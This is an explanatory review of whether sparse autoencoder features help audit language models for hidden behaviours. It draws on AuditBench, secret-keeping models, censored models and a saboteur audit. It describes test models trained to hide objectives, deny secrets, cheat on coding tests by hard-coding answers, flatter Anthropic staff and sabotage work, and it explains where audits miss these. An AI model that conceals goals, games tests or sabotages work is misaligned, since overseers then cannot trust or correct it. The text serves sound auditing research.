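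The reward-model audits haven't tested that hope yet. A fairer test would use a model that learned its objective from rewards alone, without any text that names it, and would train the SAE on the model's own conversations. The researchers would know the objective because they chose the rewards. The auditors would have to recognise it from the model's behaviour and from features whose example passages never state it.

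## Do features help auditors across a range of hidden behaviours?

The reward-model audits involved a single objective, so they can't show whether features help with other kinds of hidden behaviour. AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models from Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. On average, an SAE hardly improved an auditing agent's chances of identifying the behaviour, while several tools that don't use the model's internals improved them a lot.

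### What AuditBench compared

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of the 14 behaviours, combining two ways of planting the behaviour (sample chats or invented documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess it. The milder way was to fine-tune the model on answers with any confession edited out. The stronger way, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it produced models that confessed less.

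The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of test model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second language model writes many varied openings, and the test model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two other black-box tools that also generate their own prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

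The other white-box tools were activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict from that layer. On average, the five white-box tools helped only on the easiest models.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
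| Chats | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | −3.8 points |

Much of the best black-box tool's lead also comes from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of document-trained model, which implies an average of about 31% on the chat-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own odd behaviour is likely to produce similar text when it continues plain text, so the tool may partly be recovering the model's training data. On the chat-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The AuditBench results count against SAEs, but they don't show that black-box tools would find a behaviour that nobody had described in writing.

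### When naming the subject is enough

Features made a clear difference on one document-trained model, whose hidden behaviour was to express scepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The tool returned features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious.

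The agent based its conclusion on the model's ordinary answers, so the finding would stand even if the features' labels were wrong.

Luck probably doesn't explain the gain. If the SAE made no difference, a lead of seven or more runs would arise in at most about 1% of models. That alone wouldn't rule out luck, since Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of 56, but the features were also about the right subject. However, this model was one of the 12 they had used to tune their tools, including the filter that removes incoherent features. Asking any model about itself, including the original Llama, might also activate features for AI governance.

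The SAE wasn't the best tool even on this model. Auditors succeeded in 14 of the 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Seven extra successful runs raise the success rate by 44 percentage points on this model but by only 0.8 points across all 56 models, so SAEs could be very useful for a few behaviours and still look useless overall.

Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems that have no solution. It wrote code that returned the expected answers for the given test cases, and presented this as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned relevant features, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent would have had to set an impossible problem with visible test cases to see it.

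When the hidden behaviour is an opinion about a subject, a feature label naming that subject is nearly all an auditor needs to find it, because the obvious questions will reveal the opinion. An auditor needs much more than such a label to find a behaviour that the model shows only under particular conditions.

For some behaviours, no relevant feature activates. One pair of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this. With a black-box tool that has the model write the user's messages, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other, because the imagined users often said they worked at Anthropic.

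AuditBench tested a rather restricted use of SAEs, which gave the tool little chance to help. Its prompts were fixed, and the agent couldn't apply it to a conversation of its own choosing. An agent might do better if it could look up features for any answer, or check which features change when the user claims to work at Anthropic.

### Why evidence gets lost

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can show an agent good evidence without the agent reaching the right answer, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". They found this by also testing the tools without an agent. In one such test, a language model reads the tool's output once and makes ten guesses. In another, a language model that already knows the hidden behaviour judges whether each piece of output points to it. Some tools did well on these tests but failed to help the agent.

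One reason is that recognising evidence is much easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. A judge who knows that the model cheats on tests will see at once why a feature for programming problems matters, but the agent has to think of the cheating first. The same problem can also occur with black-box tools. One such tool was used on a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Its summaries described exactly this behaviour, but the agent misread it as flattery.

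Agents also neglect tools that would have helped them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, the agent never did. When Sheshadri and colleagues automated prompt writing, the same basic method became the best tool in the comparison.

Finally, a tool can distract the agent from a method that works. Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, gave the agent 50 summaries to read. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and often asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, below the 35.5% for chat alone, although they did better on some behaviours.

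These effects can cancel out a tool's benefits. Suppose an agent finds the hidden behaviour in 35 of 100 models by chat alone, and an SAE shows useful evidence in 40. Chat would have been enough for about 14 of those 40, so the SAE can add at most 26. If the agent draws the right conclusion from the evidence a quarter of the time, it finds six or seven more behaviours. If reading the features also makes it miss one in five of the behaviours it would have found by chat, it loses seven. The SAE then appears not to help, even though it showed useful evidence in 40 models.

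AuditBench therefore measures how much a particular SAE tool helped Haiku 4.5, not how much information the features contain. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two may narrow as agents improve. A person with time to follow up each feature might also learn more from them. But the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly, and it rarely helped even after several rounds of filtering.

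### Honesty steering and false confessions

Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench and cut the success rate to 22.3%. Its vector comes from the difference between an honest and a deceptive answer, not from an SAE. The agent sees the normal and steered answers side by side, and any difference between them looks like a clue.

Steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The agent investigated these confessions, which left less time for better ideas. Such a confession is at best a lead to check in ordinary conversation, and false leads hurt an audit when the agent has a limited budget and each one sounds alarming.

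AuditBench probably understates the harm from wrong guesses. It counts an audit as successful if one guess in ten is right, with no penalty for the other nine. In a real audit, nine false claims about a model would matter a great deal, and nobody would be there to identify the true one.

A better honesty vector may avoid much of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83–91% on AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 42–44% for an agent without steering and 35–39% for the original honesty tool. The paper attributes the gain to applying the vector differently and computing it from new contrasting examples. So the original result doesn't count against steering in general. However, most tools do best on these models, and a high success rate doesn't show that the false confessions have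 stopped.

### Models that keep a secret

Features were more useful in a simpler kind of audit, where the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in its training data.
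- Another obeys an instruction encoded in base64, for example to answer in the style of a telegram, but refuses to decode it.
- The third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

Cywiński and colleagues used a small language model as the auditor. They gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, told it what kind of secret to expect, and asked it to guess the secret.

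Choosing which features to show the auditor was a problem, because the strongest features at a token are often ones that fire on almost everything. Cywiński and colleagues adapted a formula from document search, where a word counts for more if it is common in one document but rare elsewhere. Let aᵢ be the average strength of feature i at the chosen tokens, and fᵢ the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it fires. Then

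score(i) = aᵢ × log(1/fᵢ)

Suppose one feature has an average strength of 20 and fires on one token in 10. With natural logarithms, it scores 20 × 2.3 = 46. A feature with an average strength of 8 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 8 × 9.2 = 74, so it ranks higher.

When a user asked the "gold" model for a clue, Cywiński and colleagues took the activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, before the model wrote its hint. The third feature on the resulting list was labelled "references to valuable materials, particularly gold". The user's message didn't mention gold, so nothing in the text up to that point could explain why this feature fired. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), also found a feature for the hidden word, which in that case was "smile".

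On ordinary questions, the auditor succeeded significantly more often in most settings when it saw features than when it saw the exchange alone. To check that the information came from the secret, Cywiński and colleagues repeated the test with features from the original, untuned model on the same text. These features didn't help with the secret word or the user's gender, and sometimes misled the auditor. They helped slightly with the encoded instructions, because the original model can already decode some base64.

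The result is convincing because this control rules out the possibility that the features merely restated the conversation. The control supports the claim that the fine-tuned model represents the secret, but it doesn't show that any single feature causes the model to give its hints.

The features helped less when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, which may leave nothing for a feature to detect. An auditor who wants to find hidden knowledge should therefore run the SAE on tasks that require the knowledge, such as giving a hint.

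The labels were again a weak point because they were often too broad. Cywiński and colleagues got better results for all three kinds of secret when they instead showed the auditor the tokens whose vectors most resemble the feature's direction. This list might contain the secret word itself. Another drawback of SAEs was that they might have no feature for an encoded instruction.

Auditing the secret-word model did not require an SAE either. In the same exchange about gold, the logit lens ranked "gold" first. A newer white-box method, activation oracles, uses language models trained to answer questions about activations. According to *Activation Oracles*, a summary of this work, the oracles beat every other white-box method on all three tests.

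Black-box methods that have the model continue a partly written message did best overall, succeeding more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. They did less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English word.

What the auditors knew may explain why features succeeded here but did poorly in AuditBench. An auditor who knows there is a secret word can scan a list for one. AuditBench's agent didn't know whether it was looking for political bias, flattery or cheating, so it had to interpret every feature before it could tell whether any mattered.

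### How training can make white-box tools look good

In an earlier draft of the secret-keeping study, white-box methods were the most effective in one of the three settings, according to a summary also titled *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed unrelated chats into the training data for the secret-word and gender models. The original sets contained only 300 and 500 examples that conveyed the secret, and the new sets included ten unrelated examples for each of these. In the current version, black-box methods are the most effective in all three settings.

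The reason for the change is that training on a narrow subject affects a model's activations well beyond that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the subject of the training, and an agent that could examine them identified the training objective much better than one that could only talk to the model. The paper concludes that narrow training leaves artificially strong traces compared with realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data and aims.

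If the last stage of a model's training used only documents about AI regulation, features for AI regulation may fire when someone asks the model about its goals. The auditor then finds the planted subject, but only because the training was so narrow. If the model had learned the same bias from a small part of a varied data set, those features might not fire until someone mentioned regulation.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that AuditBench has this weakness too. It should have helped the SAE, so the SAE's poor result is stronger evidence against it. Half the training data for the chat-trained models was ordinary conversation, so they are probably closer to real models in this respect, and white-box tools gave no benefit on them.

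Test models can also have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that in about a fifth, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO, because 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that reported this real defect could have been marked wrong because it wasn't the planted one.

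The opposite fault is a test model that doesn't show its intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the whole confidence interval for its lead over Qwen had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. These were presumably the smaller Qwen versions of the models, so the result doesn't directly undermine the main experiments on Llama. It does show that an auditor can fail because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour, rather than because the tool is inadequate.

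Models that learned during ordinary development to hide something would be a better test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often deny facts or evade questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts for scoring the answers.

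The simplest lie detector Casademunt and colleagues tested was to ask a censored model to judge its own answers, and the model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy and took less compute to run. The most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the model continue plain text, show it examples of truthful answers, or fine-tune it on honest answers about other subjects, though none of these removed all the falsehoods.

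Public SAEs exist for several Qwen models, so someone could add SAE features to this comparison. To be useful, the features would have to work better than simply asking the model a question. However, auditors already know what the censored models conceal, so these models can test whether a tool extracts a known secret but not whether it would lead an auditor to an unsuspected one.

### Using the original model's SAE on a fine-tuned copy

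Both AuditBench and the secret-keeping study used SAEs trained on the original models, not on the fine-tuned copies under audit. This is cheap and common, but it can hide what the fine-tuning added. Suppose an activation was x in the original model and is x + δ in the copy. As long as feature i fires in both, its strength changes by

rᵢ · δ

where rᵢ is the vector with which the encoder reads the activation. The change is large only if δ points along something that the feature already reads. If no feature responds to δ, the reconstruction stays the same and the reconstruction error grows from e to e + δ. The SAE then gives the same list of features for both models, although their activations differ.

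Fine-tuning that uses a familiar concept in a new way is therefore much easier to detect than fine-tuning that creates a new one. The original Gemma already had a concept of gold, so its SAE had features for gold, and the secret-word model activated them in unusual places. Most of AuditBench's behaviours are combinations of concepts. For example, one model inserts hidden messages about the welfare of AI systems, but only when it believes it is producing training data. There was no reason for the original model to represent that combination, so an SAE trained on that model is unlikely to have a single feature for it. An auditor might see separate features for encoding and AI welfare, and would have to work out how they are related.

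An auditor can test for this problem by running the same text through both models and comparing the reconstruction errors. If the error is much larger in the copy, the SAE is missing something that the fine-tuning introduced. Equal errors are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because a small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour.

An important advantage of using the original SAE is that both models share one set of features, so the auditor can compare them feature by feature, as Cywiński and colleagues did in their control. If she trained a new SAE on the copy, many features would differ simply because two SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A sensible compromise is to train the original SAE a little further on the copy's activations, then check whether the features of interest still fire on the same kinds of text.

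### An audit of saboteurs without features

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audits would catch a model working against the company. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. They didn't train these models to avoid detection. A human auditor then had two hours to tell the saboteurs apart from two harmless versions.

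The auditor identified all five models correctly without using SAE features. For each saboteur, he put the probability that it was one above 97%. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and he read its reports and a selection of the conversations.

The agent's own reports would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the sabotage in almost every individual conversation where it occurred, but the flags got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other, more erratic misbehaviour. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As in AuditBench, the agent had the evidence but failed to use it, even though this time the evidence was in plain English.

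More evidence from features wouldn't have solved that problem, and might have given the auditor more to sort through. Features would be more useful against a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, which Treutlein and colleagues expect to be much harder to detect. No single conversation would reveal the sabotage, so a feature that fired on the model's deliberate errors but not its accidental ones would be valuable. To confirm that a feature does this, an auditor would need examples of errors she already knows are deliberate and others she already knows are accidental.

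## Can an audit clear a model because no worrying feature appeared?

Suppose the bank auditor had found no active feature for withholding, deception or anything else that worried her. She still couldn't conclude that the assistant withholds nothing. Some researchers once hoped that SAEs would support such conclusions. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to the field's early aim of listing every feature in a model, which would make it possible to check, for example, that the model will never lie. With a complete list, the absence of active worrying features would be good evidence, but no existing SAE provides one. Besides the effects of the prompts, the layer and missing features, the SAE may spread the concept over many features, none of which looks worrying alone, or it may have the right feature, but one that often fails to fire. An auditor who sees only the list of active features can't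 tell any of these cases from a model that lacks the concept.

### Features that one SAE finds and another misses

If SAEs found all of a model's concepts, two SAEs trained on the same data would find the same ones. The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose reported was for Llama 3 8B. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, and SAEs with about 33,000 features, the overlap was 42%. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

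Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1% of the features in one SAE would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸). Evidently some features appear in nearly every run and many others hardly ever do, so training a few more SAEs would find only some of the missing features.

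Features that appear in only one SAE tend to have less accurate labels, but some are easy to understand. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature fires. An auditor using one of the other eight SAEs might not have found this feature.

A later study is more reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage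 to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

Some of the disagreement between SAEs may also be superficial. Two people can describe the same position on a map using different directions, one using north and east, the other north-east and south-east. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. An SAE may therefore contain the information an auditor needs without having a feature whose label she would recognise.

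These results suggest that a concept the model relies on heavily in ordinary text will probably have a feature in any SAE of this kind. They are weaker evidence about the concepts auditors worry about, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance as an average over web text, and a concept that matters in one conversation in a million barely affects that average. A hidden behaviour triggered by a particular string of characters could even depend on word-fragment features, the kind on which SAEs disagree most.

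### Rare concepts

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, and all four found almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The most common feature was active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Even TopK, the most successful type, recovered only 43% of the features.

Autoencoders can miss features for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, another popular type of autoencoder, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

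An SAE can lack features for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but its largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. That SAE had 34 million features, of which only about 12 million ever fired. As a rough rule, an SAE with N working features (ones that fire) had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appeared about once in N tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would require about a billion working features.

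The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's features closely matched one in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. Even much longer training may not make all features stable, since in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

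### Split concepts and unread layers

A larger SAE can represent rarer concepts, but it tends to split common ones. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 1 million features had a single feature for San Francisco, while the SAE with 34 million had eleven narrower features in its place. If "withholding information" splits in the same way, one feature might respond to undisclosed prices, another to tactful silence and a third to legal secrecy. An auditor who reads the labels one by one could dismiss each of them.

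Chanin's experiments with artificial activations show that information about a concept can be present without one feature that cleanly represents it. For almost every SAE he trained, a probe using 16 features could detect a single known concept with over 99% accuracy. Yet the SAEs' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79 with the true directions they best matched. In the harmful-intent study, a few features together also detected familiar examples much better than any single feature did.

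There is less direct evidence on how often an audit fails because it examines the wrong layer. In the reward-model audits, natural language autoencoders mentioned reward models when applied to a layer near the middle of the model, but not when applied to a later one. An auditor with an SAE for only one layer could miss a concept in the same way. SAE quality also depends on the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features generally became more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, although some Pythia models did not follow this pattern.

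### Features that fail to fire

A feature's label is based on texts on which it fires, so the label doesn't show how often the feature fails to fire on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the feature fired and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fired.

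Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for SAEs with about a million. Even among 1,347 features with very accurate labels in one of the larger SAEs, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poorly matched passages did not explain the failures. People judged 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

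These averages probably overstate how reliable features are in an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. An auditor's conversations may also differ more from the original passages than the new passages did.

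Repeating a test helps if the misses are random. A feature that fires on half of all matching texts has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of firing at least once in ten such texts. But many misses are systematic. The "living room" feature that never fires on the French phrase would still miss it in a thousand French conversations. Absorption also causes systematic misses. A general feature such as "mathematics" doesn't fire because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. Training encourages this because it favours using one feature over two. An auditor should therefore vary the language, topic and style of her prompts, and look at specific features as well as general ones.

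### What remains after a silent audit

The value of a silent audit depends on how likely the audit was to reveal the problem. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a particular problem, and d the chance that the audit would reveal it if it exists. If harmless models always produce silent audits, the chance that remains after a silent one is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Consider 1,000 models, 100 of which have the problem, so that p is 10%. The numbers here are invented, and each chance assumes that the previous conditions hold:

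- The prompts bring out the problem in 80% of cases.
- The model represents it at the SAE's layer in 80%.
- The SAE has a feature for it with a recognisable label in 50%.
- The feature fires during the test in 90%.

Multiplying these gives a d of about 29%. The audit finds the problem in 29 of the 100 bad models and finds nothing in the other 71 or in the 900 harmless ones. If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a problem is therefore 71/971, or 7.3%. That is only slightly below the initial 10%, even though each of the four conditions seemed at least as likely as not to hold.

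| Chance the audit would reveal the problem (d) | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 29% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In the same calculation, the remaining chance would fall from 7.3% to 4.5% if the SAE always had a recognisable feature, but only to 7.0% if the feature always fired.

False alarms make silence less informative. If the same audit raised an alarm on 20% of harmless models, only 720 of the 900 would be silent, and the remaining chance would be 71/791, or 9.0%. An SAE with millions of features will nearly always show something that sounds alarming, such as a fraud feature during a harmless role-play, so "no worrying feature appeared" often means that the auditor saw some and explained them away. The more readily she does that, the smaller d becomes.

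### Is silence worth anything without a measured miss rate?

The miss rate, 1 − d, is the share of real problems that the audit misses. An auditor who hasn't measured it can still learn something from a clean result. Suppose she considers a d of 10% and a d of 90% equally likely. She can then use the average, 50%. If the chance of a problem was 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 5.3%. The research on stable features gives her some reason to expect that d isn't close to zero, at least for concepts the model uses often.

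A feature's failure to fire is most useful as evidence when an auditor has already tested the feature and is making a narrow claim about it. Suppose a feature for customers' nationality fires in 95 of 100 varied conversations in which customers mention where they are from. If it doesn't fire just before the assistant quotes each of them an interest rate, the auditor has some evidence that the assistant isn't using nationality at that point. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the assistant could represent nationality in another direction or at another layer.

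On the other hand, her estimate of d may be little more than a guess, and it could be badly wrong for the problem that matters most. The SAE that lacked the concept of reward-model bias had a d near zero for the planted objective, and an auditor who didn't already know the objective would have had no way to notice. Concepts related to a hidden objective may also be rare in an SAE's training text, and SAEs cover rare concepts worst.

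Repeating the audit doesn't solve this. In the example where d is either 10% or 90%, a second audit that finds nothing would lower the remaining chance of a problem from 5.3% to 2.7% if its d were independent of the first. But if both audits use the same SAE, d is probably the same both times, and the chance falls only to 4.4%, because finding nothing again is partly evidence that the SAE is bad at detecting the problem.

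The sceptics have the better case when the claim is as broad as "nothing is wrong with this model". An auditor can test an SAE on examples of a concept she can name, but not on a problem nobody has thought of. Finding no worrying feature might reasonably affect which tests she runs next, but without a measured miss rate it is a poor reason to approve a model.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted behaviours

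A developer could estimate d by planting problems in copies of the model it wants to audit. Auditors would examine these copies, mixed with harmless ones, without knowing which were which. The miss rate would be the share of bad copies they missed, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of harmless copies they flagged. Anthropic's exercise with three saboteurs and two harmless models had this form, but five models are far too few to estimate either rate.

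Catching all ten bad copies of a model would still leave a lot of doubt about an audit's miss rate, because an audit that misses 26% of bad copies would catch all ten about 5% of the time. At that miss rate, finding no worrying feature would lower a 10% chance of a problem only to 2.8%.

AuditBench shows that the estimate also depends on how the developer plants the problem. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, which used no features, succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents and about 31% on models trained on sample chats. If those rates were the chances of raising an alarm when a model has the problem, and there were no false alarms, an audit that raised no alarm would lower a 10% chance of a problem to 1.6% in the first case and 7.1% in the second. AuditBench doesn't measure how often an audit raises no alarm, because its agent always makes ten guesses.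 To measure that, a developer would have to let the agent report that it found nothing.

Planted behaviours probably make audits look better than they are, since narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A developer could partly correct for this by mixing the planted behaviour into varied training data and by using several planting methods. The auditor could then use the highest miss rate across those methods. This rate would cover only the kinds of problem the developer thought to plant, but it would replace a guess about d with a number others could check.

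### What reference feature atlases add

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, July 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much of a model a set of features leaves out. Wu and Che trained a single set of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, on four language models at once. To audit a fifth model, they keep the features and their labels and fit only a new decoder, which predicts the fifth model's activations from the atlas features. They then train a second, smaller SAE on the residual, the part of the activations that the atlas fails to predict.

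The strengths of the atlas features come from running the four reference models, not the audited model, on the text. If a deception feature is inactive on one of the audited model's answers, this means only that the reference models didn't activate it when they processed that answer. Anything specific to the audited model's activity can appear only in the residual.

That residual can be large. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral-7B and 73% in Qwen2.5-7B when those models were not among the four. An auditor who saw such figures would know not to conclude much from the absence of a worrying feature. But a large residual doesn't mean that a model is strange. Even when Qwen was one of the four, the atlas left 53% of its variance unexplained, so much of the residual is variance the atlas misses even in familiar models.

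Wu and Che tested the residual on copies of Mistral and Qwen with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. They ranked the residual features by how much more active each was on answers that showed the objective than on ordinary answers. A feature for the objective came first in every run. On the Mistral copies, the best such feature in an ordinary SAE ranked 12th on average. The difference would matter to an auditor who reads only the top few features, but one who reads the top 20 would usually find the objective either way.

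The atlas method also had help in this test that a real auditor wouldn't have. Wu and Che trained the residual SAEs on answers that already showed the planted objective, alongside matched ordinary answers. An auditor could do the same only if she knew which behaviour to look for and how to produce it. The result therefore doesn't give a miss rate for unknown problems, though the same method could be part of a blind test with planted behaviours.

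Wu and Che acknowledge that an atlas can also miss a problem that all the reference models share, because it treats whatever they have in common as normal. If customer ratings had taught all four to leave out unwelcome fees, the atlas could represent the habit with its shared features, and the bank's assistant would not stand out for doing the same.
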